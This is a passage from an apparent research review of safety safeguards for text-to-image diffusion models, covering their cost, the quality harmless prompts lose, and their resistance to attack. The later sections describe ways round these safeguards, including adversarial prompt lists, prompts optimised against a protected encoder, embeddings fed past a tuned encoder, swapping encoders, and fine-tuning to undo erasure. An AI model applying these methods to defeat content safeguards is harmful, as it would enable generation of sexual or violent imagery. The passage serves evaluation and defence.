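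The classifier missed 5.48% of the sexual prompts in I2P and at most 2.78% in the other sets of sexual prompts. Qi and colleagues present these figures as attack success rates and compare them with the share of unsafe images from ESD, SLD and SafeGen. That comparison is misleading because a prompt that the classifier catches can still produce an unsafe image after the search. The reduction in nudity detections is a fairer measure. SafeGuider removed 83.3% of them on I2P, slightly more than ESD (81.0%), and 82.6% on P4D, far more than ESD (58.6%).

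Harmless prompts were almost unaffected. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.15% of COCO captions and 0.70% of captions from the collection used in training, and the CLIPScore on COCO was the same as the original model's. But these harmless prompts are all plain captions of photographs, while some of the unsafe ones are written the way people write for image generators, with artists' names and phrases such as "digital illustration". The classifier may have learned to recognise this style as well as unsafe meaning. Testing it on harmless prompts written by users of image generators would show whether it has.

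### The cost of each image

Most of these methods add work to every image they correct, whereas tuned encoders and edited denoisers add no time once they are in use. Using SD v1.4 with 50 steps, Park and colleagues measured 5.5 seconds per image without protection, 7.7 with CALM and 17.7 with STG. SAFREE took about as long as CALM.

The projections themselves are quick. Most of the extra time in SAFREE and CALM comes from the image side, where they need additional predictions from the denoiser. Park and colleagues measured these times on harmful prompts. CALM should be faster on harmless ones, because it skips both corrections when routing selects no category.

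STG is slow because it has to trace the safety score back through the scoring model and the denoiser to the embedding. The added time depends on how often it does this. Na and colleagues timed a batch of four images at 15.8 seconds without protection, 23.2 with SAFREE and between 23.9 and 50.8 with STG. STG blocked nudity for 79% of Ring-A-Bell prompts at its fastest setting and 92% at its slowest.

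Nearly all the time SafeGuider adds is spent on the prompts it flags. On the hardware that Qi and colleagues used, generation took 65.0 seconds per prompt, and the classifier added 0.04 seconds. With the search, the average rose to 76.9 seconds. A service that receives mostly harmless prompts would rarely run the search.

Memory may limit STG more than time does. It needed 45.4 GB on the graphics card, compared with 8.2 GB for the unprotected model and 13.6 GB for SAFREE. Storing numbers at half precision reduced STG's memory use to 22.8 GB with little effect on safety.

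## What do harmless prompts lose?

Most of these safeguards also change the images generated from harmless prompts. Papers usually measure this effect with FID and CLIPScore, which often show little or no loss. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* re-tested eight methods on SD v1.4 with two stricter benchmarks, TIFA and GenEval. Several of the protected models had become much worse at following ordinary prompts.

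### Eight methods on two stricter tests

The study generated one image for each of TIFA's 4,081 prompts and had the model Qwen-3-32B answer 25,829 questions about the images. GenEval has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of three giraffes", and checks whether the right objects appear. The study averaged four of its tasks (single objects, pairs of objects, colours and counts) and left out two that SD v1.4 nearly always fails.

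The table gives each drop as a percentage of the unprotected model's score. STEREO is a two-stage weight edit designed to resist adversarial prompts. SAGE, the study's own method, extends DES.

| Method | What it changes | TIFA | Drop | GenEval | Drop | CLIPScore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | Nothing | 76.3 | – | 60.8 | – | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| DES | Text encoder | 71.6 | 6.2% | 56.7 | 6.8% | 25.5 | 16.23 |
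| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 63.1 | 17.3% | 54.2 | 10.9% | 23.9 | 20.67 |
| SafeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.7 | 20.4% | 39.5 | 35.0% | 22.4 | 32.31 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 60.1 | 21.2% | 39.1 | 35.7% | 22.3 | 33.40 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 74.8 | 2.0% | 56.2 | 7.6% | 26.0 | 17.51 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 69.9 | 8.4% | 46.7 | 23.2% | 24.6 | 21.69 |
| MACE | Denoiser | 62.6 | 18.0% | 36.2 | 40.5% | 23.8 | 24.87 |
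| SLD | Guidance formula | 73.9 | 3.1% | 58.4 | 3.9% | 25.5 | 21.85 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 75.4 | 1.2% | 59.8 | 1.6% | 26.4 | 15.93 |

SD v1.4 itself gets nearly a quarter of TIFA's questions wrong. At about 6.3 questions per image, DES adds roughly three mistakes per ten images and AdvUnlearn adds about eight.

Tuned encoders lost between 1.2% and 21.2% on TIFA, and weight edits lost between 2.0% and 18.0%, so neither family reliably loses less. RECE had the smallest loss of the weight edits, but an operator could make its changes to the embedding instead, so the place of the intervention explains little here. RECE and SLD also protect less than DES. Adversarial and unsafe prompts succeeded 18.1% of the time against RECE and 59.8% against SLD, compared with 1.0% against DES. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP cover far more kinds of content than the other tuned encoders.

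AdvUnlearn is the only method that lost less on GenEval than on TIFA, probably because its retain prompts begin with "a photo of", as GenEval's do. Compared with the original model, its scores fell only slightly for single objects (from 98.1 to 96.3) and colours (from 73.4 to 72.9). For two objects in one picture, which the retain set doesn't cover, the score fell from 34.9 to 20.5.

Losses are larger on longer prompts. The study took 100 harmless prompts, averaging 66 words, from the DPG-Bench benchmark and had GPT-4o score the images. The original model scored 56.1, SAGE 53.0, STEREO 44.7, DES 44.5 and AdvUnlearn 34.0. DES lost about 21%, more than three times its loss on TIFA. The exact figures are uncertain with only 100 prompts, but serious users of image generators often write prompts this detailed.

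### What FID and CLIPScore miss

By FID, DES improved the model, from 17.23 to 16.23. TIFA's categories give a different picture.

| Type of question | SD v1.4 | DES | AdvUnlearn | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 84.1 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 83.5 |
| Material | 83.7 | 74.6 | 74.6 | 83.7 |
| Colour | 79.9 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 79.6 |
| Object | 78.9 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 77.6 |
| Counting | 63.6 | 59.3 | 44.5 | 61.1 |
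| Shape | 58.0 | 53.6 | 37.7 | 58.0 |
| Spatial relation | 52.9 | 51.7 | 41.9 | 53.8 |

DES lost 13 points on food, 6.2 on colours and 4.3 on counts. AdvUnlearn lost most on shapes and counts, which don't appear in its retain prompts, and less on the objects that do. The shape scores may be imprecise, because nearly all of them are multiples of 1/69, which suggests the category contains only about 69 questions. If so, RECE's 8.7-point gain over the original model on shapes amounts to six answers.

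FID is calculated without the prompts, so it can improve while images match their prompts less well. If a user asks for soup, a convincing photograph of pasta is as good for FID as one of soup. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern with ESD, which edits the model's weights. Of the nine safeguards they compared on ordinary images, ESD had the best FID (24.38, against 25.15 for the original model) and the worst CLIPScore (29.25, against 31.31).

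The case against CLIPScore is weaker than the study suggests. The study gives examples where the wrong image had the higher CLIPScore, such as a bird without the yellow beak that its prompt specified. It also reports that DES's CLIPScore was close to 0.30 in every TIFA category, including food. But this compares the level of CLIPScore with the fall in TIFA score. To show that CLIPScore missed the damage to food, the study would also need the original model's CLIPScore for each category.

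CLIPScore did well at comparing whole models. It ranks the ten models in the first table in the same order as TIFA, apart from a tie between DES and SLD, and the correlation between the two columns is 0.97. But its scale is compressed, so a substantial loss can look negligible. In this table, a fall of one point in CLIPScore goes with a fall of about four points on TIFA. On another benchmark, T2I-CompBench++, AdvUnlearn's score for drawing the right number of objects fell from 0.45 to 0.21, while its CLIPScore there fell only from 0.31 to 0.29. The small CLIPScore losses in earlier papers were therefore signs of a real problem, which FID did not reveal.

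### Do the embeddings bunch together?

The study attributes the losses of tuned encoders to what it calls semantic collapse. After tuning, the embeddings of harmless prompts bunch together and their nearest neighbours change. "Three golden retrievers" should be close to "three dogs" and far from "cat". If the tuned encoder moves all three closer together and changes which are nearest to each other, the denoiser has less information for drawing three dogs rather than two.

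To measure the bunching, the study scales each prompt's embedding to length 1 and calculates the spread:

S = (1/B) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

B is the number of prompts, zᵢ the scaled embedding of prompt i and z̄ the average of all the embeddings. The spread ratio is the tuned encoder's spread divided by the original encoder's. For vectors of length 1, the formula simplifies to

S = 1 − ‖z̄‖²

The more similar the directions of the vectors, the longer their average. If its length rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the spread falls by about 20%, from 0.64 to 0.51. The squared length is the average cosine similarity between prompts, which rises here from 0.36 to 0.49.

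The other measure, neighbour overlap, compares each prompt's K nearest neighbours before and after tuning:

J = (neighbours in both lists) / (neighbours in either list)

With K = 5, a prompt that keeps four of its five neighbours has an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, because the two lists together contain six different prompts.

| Encoder | Spread ratio | Neighbour overlap | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.96 | 0.63 | 75.4 |
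| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.71 | 0.50 | 63.1 |

Encoders with less spread tend to have lower TIFA scores, and Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP follow the same trend. But the comparison covers only a handful of encoders, and neighbour overlap is nearly the same for DES and AdvUnlearn even though their TIFA scores differ by 8.5 points.

The study also compared TIFA's eleven categories within DES. The drop in TIFA had a correlation of −0.86 with the spread ratio and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. Food had the lowest spread ratio (0.68) and the largest drop. With eleven data points, a measured correlation of −0.86 is compatible with a true value between about −0.54 and −0.96. Even that range assumes that the categories are independent, which isn't quite true because one prompt can have questions in several categories. The link is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

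A link doesn't establish that embedding collapse causes the mistakes. Tuning may change some prompts' embeddings more than others, and a large change could both bring embeddings together and spoil the picture in some other way. The formulas also treat each prompt's embedding as a single vector, whereas the denoiser of SD v1.4 takes 77 as input. Collapse can't explain all of the lost quality, because MACE doesn't change the text encoder and still lost 18.0% on TIFA.

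The study doesn't explain why DES harms food prompts most. One guess is that DES moves unsafe prompts towards the harmless prompts least like them, and some of these targets are about food (one describes granola bars). If many are, tuning would crowd the part of the embedding space that holds food prompts. Counting the targets about food would be an easy way to check.

### SAGE: keeping prompts apart

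DES, Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP already have losses that keep harmless prompts in place. These losses treat each prompt separately, so prompts can still move relative to each other. If every harmless prompt keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to its old embedding, each embedding can turn by up to about 18 degrees. Two prompts that were 20 degrees apart could then end up in the same place, or 56 degrees apart, which would lower their similarity from 0.94 to 0.55.

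SAGE adds two losses to DES that compare harmless prompts with one another. One penalises a loss of spread:

L_spread = max(0, S₀ − S)

S₀ is the original encoder's spread, and S is the tuned encoder's. The loss is zero if the spread stays the same or grows. A version that also penalised growth did worse on both safety and CLIPScore.

The other loss preserves the pattern of similarities among neighbours. For each harmless prompt, SAGE finds the 15 prompts that the original encoder considers most similar, then compares these pairs before and after tuning:

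L_structure = 1 − mean of s(i, j) · s₀(i, j)

Here s₀ and s are the cosine similarities of prompts i and j under the original and tuned encoders, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their mean product is then the correlation coefficient, so the loss is zero when the correlation between the two sets of similarities is 1. Correlation doesn't change if all the similarities rise by the same amount, so this loss alone could fail to penalize uniform bunching, which the spread loss covers.

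Harmless prompts originally had some similarity to "nudity", so a loss that preserves the old pattern could restore that similarity. SAGE therefore adds the original embedding of "nudity" to each harmless prompt's new embedding before calculating s. In a smaller test, removing this step raised the average attack success rate from 1.1% to 4.3%.

| Training | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
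| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| DES with the spread loss | 74.5 | 26.2 | 15.74 | 1.1% |
| DES with the structure loss | 76.0 | 26.2 | 15.99 | 1.7% |
| SAGE (both) | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |

SAGE recovered about four fifths of what DES had lost on TIFA, with almost no reduction in safety. The structure loss alone recovered slightly more, but the 0.6-point difference may be due to chance because there was only one image per prompt.

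This experiment is better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlations, because it changes the geometry directly and the TIFA score recovers. However, both new losses also hold harmless prompts in place more firmly in general, and the study doesn't control for this by testing a version of DES that simply gives more weight to its existing preservation loss. SAGE also still changes the embeddings considerably. In a test with 400 harmless prompts, the rank correlation between old and new distances was 0.65, compared with 0.34 for DES. An encoder can apparently rearrange its prompts a good deal while the diffusion model still draws nearly everything correctly.

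The researchers tested their own method on benchmarks they chose. They also chose the number of neighbours, 15, using a sample of the prompts from their final tests. Other values between 5 and 100 gave average ASRs from 1.4% to 4.1%, with no clear pattern, so the reported 1.2% may make SAGE look slightly safer than it is. Its CLIPScore stayed between 26.3 and 26.5 throughout, which makes the result on harmless prompts seem more reliable than the result on safety.

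SAGE also does worse on harmless prompts when it covers more than nudity. On SD v1.5, a version also trained on violence and illegal activity had a CLIPScore of 24.9, compared with 26.3 for the version that covers only nudity and 26.5 for the original model. The paper doesn't report a TIFA score for the broader version, but among the models in the first table, a CLIPScore near 24.9 would correspond to a TIFA score of about 70.

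The study's main tables omit the embedding sanitisers. SAFREE appears only in an appendix, with a CLIPScore of 25.8 on SD v1.5, and Embedding Sanitizer isn't included. In the test by Qiu and colleagues, Embedding Sanitizer lowered CLIPScore by 1%, compared with almost 4% for DES in the newer study. That is a hopeful sign for counts and colours, but none of these studies tested Embedding Sanitizer with TIFA.

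### Conflicting results for Safe-CLIP

Safe-CLIP has the worst TIFA score in the first table, but other researchers found that it did very little damage. The CLIPScores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Source | FID, SD v1.4 | FID, Safe-CLIP | CLIPScore, SD v1.4 | CLIPScore, Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* | 17.23 | 33.40 | 26.5 | 22.3 |
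| Park and colleagues | 24.53 | 25.87 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 25.15 | 26.49 | 31.31 | 30.84 |

In Poppi and colleagues' own test, FID rose from 14.7 to 15.7, which is consistent with the two lower rows. So three teams found that Safe-CLIP raised FID by 1.0 to 1.3 points, and one found a rise of 16.2.

The number of test images doesn't explain this. The first two studies in the table both used 10,000, and a difference in protocol should affect the unprotected model too. Bias probably doesn't explain it either, because SafeR-CLIP, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, did almost as badly.

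The most plausible cause is that the two studies used different encoders. Qiu and colleagues used the one that Safe-CLIP's developers provide. The newer study generally used public versions of existing methods, but for Safe-CLIP it followed the implementation in the SafeR-CLIP paper. For that paper, Yousaf and colleagues had retrained Safe-CLIP for nine epochs in batches of 48, whereas the original training used batches of 128. They gave no CLIPScore on harmless prompts for the original model, so their paper doesn't show how much the retrained encoder had lost.

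The newer study's appendix supports this explanation. For SD v1.5, which has the same text encoder and a nearly identical denoiser, it lists a CLIPScore of 25.7 with Safe-CLIP, only 0.7 below the original model. Other entries in the table, such as the nudity detections for the original model and for DES, match the figures in the original DES paper. The Safe-CLIP score may also come from that paper, in which case it was measured with another copy of the encoder.

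One result suggests that the newer study used the public encoder instead. In that study, Safe-CLIP reduced nudity detections on I2P by 34%, from 613 to 405, very close to the 33% that Qiu and colleagues measured with the public encoder. The encoder that Yousaf and colleagues retrained lowered the share of sexual images from 24.6% to 1.6%, so the newer study's nudity results should have been much better if it used that encoder. Different detector settings might explain the discrepancy, so it remains unclear which encoder the study used.

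The 21.2% drop is a poor guide to the public version of Safe-CLIP, which lowered CLIPScore by about 1.5% in Qiu and colleagues' test. In the newer study, RECE lowered CLIPScore by a similar 1.9% and TIFA by 2.0%, so the public version's TIFA loss may also be closer to 2% than to 20%. Running TIFA on the public encoder would measure that loss directly.

### Art, medicine and history

The prompts in TIFA and GenEval mostly describe everyday scenes, and these prompts are the easiest for a safeguard to leave unaffected. A safeguard is more likely to interfere with a request for a surgical diagram, a boxing match, a war memorial or a classical nude, but there is much less evidence about such requests.

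Most of the evidence on what harmless prompts lose comes from embeddings. Park and colleagues found that their classifier mistook many harmless terms for unsafe ones. They also compared three ways of correcting embeddings, each using 16 directions. Deleting unsafe directions from every prompt changed harmless terms the most. Moving prompts from unsafe terms towards safe counterparts changed them less, and doing so only for the relevant categories changed them least. Neither finding shows how often a request for a surgical diagram still produces one.

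Sample pictures from CALM's developers suggest that the problem also affects the generated images. On harmless prompts close to unsafe subjects, two add-ons for SLD and SAFREE noticeably altered details, while CALM kept more of the requested content. But the developers chose these few examples and gave no count of how often each method fails.

Another example from Park and colleagues shows how hard it is to define failure. For a prompt classed as unsafe, CALM put clothes on a statue and kept the rest of the scene, which they present as a success. An art teacher who wanted a picture of a classical sculpture would probably consider it a failure. The adversarial prompts in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also include one for a painting of the goddess Venus, so a method scores better if it refuses to draw a subject found in many museums.

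Nudity detectors add to this pressure because they also flag feet, bellies and armpits, which made up 350 of the 613 detections in SD v1.4's images for I2P. A safeguard can therefore improve its erasure rate considerably by covering up swimmers, athletes and patients, and neither FID nor TIFA would detect this loss unless their prompts included such people.

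## How well does the protection hold against hostile users?

How well the protection holds depends mostly on what the user can access. A customer of a closed service can only type prompts. Someone with a working copy of the protected model can also search for inputs that defeat it, and someone who has the model's files can change or delete the safeguard. A method that stops nearly every hostile customer of a closed service can therefore offer no protection once the files are public.

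### Users who can only type prompts

Qiu and colleagues designed Embedding Sanitizer to protect against hostile users. They assume the attacker can't inspect the service's internals but can submit many versions of a prompt, including ones prepared on an open model. Researchers usually simulate such an attacker with fixed lists of adversarial prompts.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, published in July 2026, tested nine protected versions of SD v1.4 with four of these lists and the sexual prompts from I2P. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

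| Method | What it changes | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | P4D | I2P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | Nothing | 42.7 | 98.1 | 80.4 | 82.4 | 34.3 | 67.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| DES | Text encoder | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| SAGE | Text encoder | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| STEREO | Denoiser | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
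| MACE | Denoiser | 2.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| RECE | Denoiser | 6.5 | 15.9 | 36.1 | 26.1 | 6.0 | 18.1 |
| SafeR-CLIP | Text encoder | 16.1 | 73.8 | 24.6 | 43.0 | 17.9 | 35.1 |
| Safe-CLIP | Text encoder | 17.7 | 65.4 | 25.2 | 57.7 | 24.0 | 38.1 |
| SLD | Guidance formula | 31.5 | 98.1 | 74.3 | 74.3 | 20.8 | 59.8 |

Tuned encoders have both the best results and some of the worst, and the weight edits range from 2.5% to 18.1%. The part of the model a method changes is therefore a poor predictor of how well it resists hostile prompts.

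The ranking of the top two methods, DES and AdvUnlearn, is not reliable either. Ring-A-Bell has only 107 prompts here, so DES's 2.8% is three prompts, which account for the whole gap between the two. The gap between either method and RECE is far too large for a few prompts to explain.

A method's results on ordinary unsafe prompts do not reliably predict its results on adversarial ones. RECE and MACE have similar rates on I2P (6.0% and 6.3%), but RECE let through four times as many MMA-Diffusion prompts as MACE. SLD reduced the rate on I2P by more than a third but did not change it on Ring-A-Bell.

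The main comparison includes no embedding sanitisers. A smaller one on SD v1.5 includes the sanitiser SAFREE, which had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 44.3% over four adversarial lists, compared with 23.6% for UCE, 15.4% for ESD and 3.0% for SalUn. The smaller comparison also includes prompt filters, whose ASR is based on whether they catch the prompt. Their ASR was 40.2% for Microsoft's filter, 30.3% for OpenAI's and 5.9% for GuardT2I, a research system.

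These lists mostly test nudity. For violence, hate and four other categories, the study used only the ordinary I2P prompts. The average ASR on SD v1.5 fell from 30.1% to 14.5% with UCE, 5.1% with AdvUnlearn and 2.2% with a version of DES trained on more kinds of harm. The study counted unsafe images with Q16, the less reliable detector. It is still largely unknown how well these methods would work against someone deliberately seeking violent images.

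### Why papers disagree about the same method

The attack success rate (ASR) of Ring-A-Bell prompts against SAFREE was 11.4% in SAFREE's own paper, 27.8% in the CALM paper, about 64% in the STG paper and 76.6% in the comparison on SD v1.5. Each team can use a different list of prompts from the Ring-A-Bell attack, and some lists succeed more often than others even against an unprotected model, where the ASR was 83.1% in the SAFREE paper and 98.1% in the newest study.

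The measured attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the detector and its threshold. When the newest study ran three classifiers on the images from AdvUnlearn's encoder, the ASR was 6.8% with Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, 2.6% with Q16 and 3.2% with a third classifier.

Papers also define success differently. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *PATRONUS*, generated five images per prompt and counted the attack as successful if human judges found at least one of them unsafe. If each image independently had a 6% chance of being unsafe, the ASR under this rule would be

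1 − (1 − 0.06)⁵ ≈ 27%

One team measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 28% for ESD on MMA-Diffusion prompts, while the SafeRedir paper reported 5.87%. The rule for counting successful attacks could explain much of that gap, although the two teams may also have used different versions of ESD and judged images differently. ASR is therefore most useful for comparing methods within one paper.

### Users who can optimise against the protected model

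Fixed lists contain prompts that worked against other models. A more determined attacker runs the protected model and adjusts the prompt until the safeguard fails. AdvUnlearn let through only 0.4% of prompts from the fixed lists, but when Zhang and colleagues optimised prompts against its encoder, 21.13% succeeded. The rate rose to 39.44% (56 of 142 prompts) when the attacker could also supply a continuous embedding, a vector that need not match any word. These tests used different prompts from the fixed lists, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the increase is too large for that to explain.

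Weight edits have the same weakness, to very different degrees. Against optimised prompts, ESD did much worse than AdvUnlearn and SalUn did better.

The test with three classifiers also used optimised prompts, 310 of them with two images each. SAGE had ASRs of 1.3% to 2.3%, slightly below AdvUnlearn's, while the unprotected model's were 84.5% to 95.5%. The search for these prompts used only the text encoder, whereas the one that reached 21.13% also used the denoiser's responses, which may be why it was more successful. The study didn't test SAGE against the stronger search, so SAGE's low ASRs don't establish that it is harder to defeat than AdvUnlearn.

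Anyone who can run such a search on their own copy of the model could usually remove the safeguard from it as well. The greater danger is that the resulting prompts also work on other systems. If a closed service uses a published encoder such as AdvUnlearn's, an attacker can optimise prompts on a private copy and then enter them into the service. This is harder if the service trains its own encoder and keeps it secret.

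### Inputs that skip the encoder

A continuous embedding replaces a token's vector at the encoder's input, which gives the attacker far more freedom than a fixed vocabulary. But the embedding still passes through the encoder's tuned layers, which presumably helped to stop the other 86 prompts.

Encoder tuning has no effect if a user can pass a prompt embedding directly to the denoiser, however well the tuned encoder scored on adversarial prompts. The user can compute the embedding with the public CLIP encoder, and the frozen denoiser will use it to generate what the original model would have generated. A sanitiser can still clean such an embedding, but only if the embedding has to pass through it before reaching the denoiser.

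An edited denoiser, unlike a tuned text encoder, still processes embeddings that users load themselves, but Lu and colleagues' optimised embeddings often brought erased concepts back. A service that relies on encoder tuning should therefore accept only text and turn off custom embeddings.

### Users who hold the files

Anyone with the model files can delete a separate sanitiser or replace a tuned encoder with the original public one, and the denoiser can then generate everything it could before.

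A developer could prevent the swap by training a new model with a private encoder and releasing only the tuned version, so that users have no original to restore. This would make misuse harder but not impossible, because users could still retrain the encoder or learn an embedding that makes the unchanged denoiser draw the concept.

Weight edits are harder to delete but easy to undo with training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned protected denoisers on 200 captioned unsafe images, then used their version of CLIPScore to measure how well the new pictures matched unsafe prompts. A black image scored about 15 to 16, while ESD reached 32.5 after one training step and SafeGen reached 34.2 within ten. Anyone who retrained a publicly released ESD model could probably remove its protection.

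### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

A safeguard can also fail when nobody is attacking it. Companies and hobbyists often fine-tune image models on their own pictures to add a style or a subject. Alam and colleagues built SPQR to test whether safety survives this. They protected SD v1.5 with eleven methods, fine-tuned each model on harmless images and captions, and measured how the share of unsafe images changed. Their robustness score is

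R = 1 / (1 + exp(Δ))

where Δ is the rise in that share. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a lower score means that the model became less safe.

The table shows eight of the methods. The first three columns of scores come from training on about 5,000 captioned photographs from COCO, and differ in how much of the model the training could change. The last two columns come from training the whole denoiser on captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi, or on artistic and medical images. FMN (Forget-Me-Not) is an older weight edit.

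| Method | Whole denoiser | Cross-attention only | LoRA | Other languages | Art and medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.942 | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.855 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.786 | 0.819 | 0.571 | 0.846 |
| SalUn | 0.726 | 0.869 | 1.000 | 0.550 | 0.872 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.657 | 0.950 | 0.291 | 0.652 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.756 | 0.819 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.549 | 0.923 | 0.340 | 0.826 |
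| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.138 | 0.292 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.113 | 0.146 | 0.259 | 0.335 |

RECE and UCE, which calculate new key and value matrices directly, held up best overall. Results for methods that train the denoiser varied widely, from SalUn to FMN. AdvUnlearn, the most resistant method on the fixed prompt lists, was among the worst here. Captions in other languages did more damage than art or medical images for every method in the table.

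Alam and colleagues' explanation is that RECE and UCE make edits that account for the model's wider range of outputs. A more specific possibility is that both methods give an unsafe word almost the same keys and values as a harmless replacement. Ordinary captions contain no unsafe words, so training on them would do little to make the denoiser distinguish the two again. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

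For most methods, LoRA training weakened the protection less than training the whole denoiser did, probably because LoRA can make only limited changes. It did more damage when Alam and colleagues gave it more capacity by raising its rank from 4 to 16. UCE's score fell from 0.923 to 0.671 and AdvUnlearn's from 0.194 to 0.061.

Hostile prompts made some of the differences larger. After the whole denoiser was fine-tuned on COCO, ESD scored 0.020 on Ring-A-Bell prompts and AdvUnlearn 0.011, while RECE and MACE both stayed near 0.73. The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem, because AdvUnlearn's FID improved by 57 points after fine-tuning and its CLIPScore also rose.

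The ranking is more trustworthy than the scores. The paper measures harm in percentage points, so by its formula, AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 means a rise of only about 1.7 points, which hardly fits the paper's description of a collapse. Other scores seem impossible. SalUn's 1.000 would require the share of unsafe images to fall by more than seven points, but its safety score before fine-tuning implies that only 0.2% of images were unsafe. Unless the two scores come from very different prompts, the paper can't have used exactly this formula to produce the table.

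The same doubt applies to a small follow-up, in which Alam and colleagues applied three of the methods again after fine-tuning. They recovered 86% of the original safety level for RECE, 81% for ESD and 60% for FMN. But RECE's score of 0.980 implies that it had become safer, which would have left nothing to recover. It is still sensible for operators to test safety again after any fine-tuning, and repeating RECE takes only seconds.

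SPQR also provides little evidence about text-side methods as a group, because it doesn't include Safe-CLIP or any sanitiser and doesn't specify whether its AdvUnlearn model had a tuned encoder or a tuned denoiser. If the encoder was tuned, the result is a reason for concern about that approach, because training the denoiser on the encoder's output may have taught the denoiser to respond to unsafe meaning that the encoder had only disguised.

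### Patronus: weights that resist retraining

Li and colleagues designed Patronus for models whose weights are public. It changes the two networks that produce the image, not the text encoder. Patronus trains the decoder, which turns the denoiser's compressed output into the final image, to return a blank image for unsafe content. It trains the denoiser to predict zero noise for unsafe images, which stops it from constructing them.

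A further stage makes these changes hard to reverse. At each iteration, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy of the network on unsafe images, as an attacker would, with randomly chosen training settings. It then checks whether the copy can produce unsafe images again and updates the real network:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ′)

Here θ stands for the real network's parameters, θ′ for those of the copy after the simulated attack, and η for the size of the update. The loss L is small when the copy still fails on unsafe content. A second loss preserves the network's performance on harmless images. AdvUnlearn also trains against a simulated attacker, but one that changes the prompt instead of the weights.

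In the fine-tuning test that undid ESD in one step, Patronus's score stayed at about 17.5 throughout, close to that of a black image. Its protection held against attackers with up to 2,000 images and 500 steps. Beyond that, the model sometimes produced unsafe pictures. Li and colleagues estimate that breaking Patronus takes ten times as much data and 25 times as much computation as breaking the older methods.

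Patronus also did well against users who only type prompts, with attack success rates of 3% on I2P and SneakyPrompt and 1% on MMA-Diffusion. It wrongly blocked about 1% of harmless prompts, and its FID was almost the same as the original model's.

The two protected networks may not be equally strong. When Li and colleagues paired the protected denoiser with the original decoder and retrained the denoiser on 3,000 unsafe images, some training settings brought its error on those images close to the original model's. The error stayed slightly higher, which they count as a success, but the margin is small.

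Like the weight edits, Patronus makes sense only for a new model whose developer never releases an unprotected version.

### Starting from a picture

All the attack success rates above are for attacks through prompts or embeddings, so they don't cover users who upload a starting picture. If the accompanying prompt is harmless, a text-side safeguard has nothing to remove. Weight edits offer only partial protection. When Lu and colleagues gave half-finished images to models edited with UCE or ESD-u, the models often completed the erased concept.

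The decoder in Patronus is more promising for this purpose because it responds to the content of the picture, whatever the prompt. Its training included compressed versions of unsafe photographs, and a starting picture enters Stable Diffusion in the same compressed form. However, Li and colleagues tested it only with prompts. A closed service can get similar protection by running an image filter on both the uploaded picture and the generated one, since an attacker without access to the code can't switch the filter off.

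## Does the protection carry over to other image models?

Text-side safeguards appear to carry over to other image models less widely than developers often suggest. A trained encoder or sanitiser works well on close relatives of its original model, but it can lose much of its effect when someone has fine-tuned the denoiser. Many current models have no CLIP encoder to replace, so operators who reuse the method on them have to repeat the training or calculation with each model's own encoder.

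### One encoder, several denoisers

Zhang and colleagues trained AdvUnlearn's encoder with SD v1.4 and then put it, without further training, into SD v1.5 and two community models, DreamShaper and Protogen, which are fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion to produce a particular look. The table gives results for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Model | ASR, own encoder | ASR, AdvUnlearn's encoder | FID, before and after | CLIPScore, before and after |
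|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70, 19.34 | 0.311, 0.290 |
| SD v1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86, 19.27 | 0.311, 0.289 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63, 24.47 | 0.314, 0.298 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01, 27.40 | 0.312, 0.295 |

The encoder blocked 83% of the successful attacks on SD v1.5, 48% on Protogen and only 32% on DreamShaper. Image quality fell in all three models. CLIPScore fell slightly less in the two community models than in SD v1.5, but FID rose more. DreamShaper's users would therefore lose about as much quality as SD v1.5's users, for far less protection.

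Embedding Sanitizer, which cleans the encoder's output, worked about equally well on SD v1.1 to v1.5. Qiu and colleagues measured erasure rates of 88% to 92% on SneakyPrompt, about 99% on Ring-A-Bell and 84% to 90% on MMA-Diffusion. The test was easy because the five versions are stages in the training of one model. It included no community models, so it doesn't show whether the sanitiser would have the same trouble with DreamShaper.

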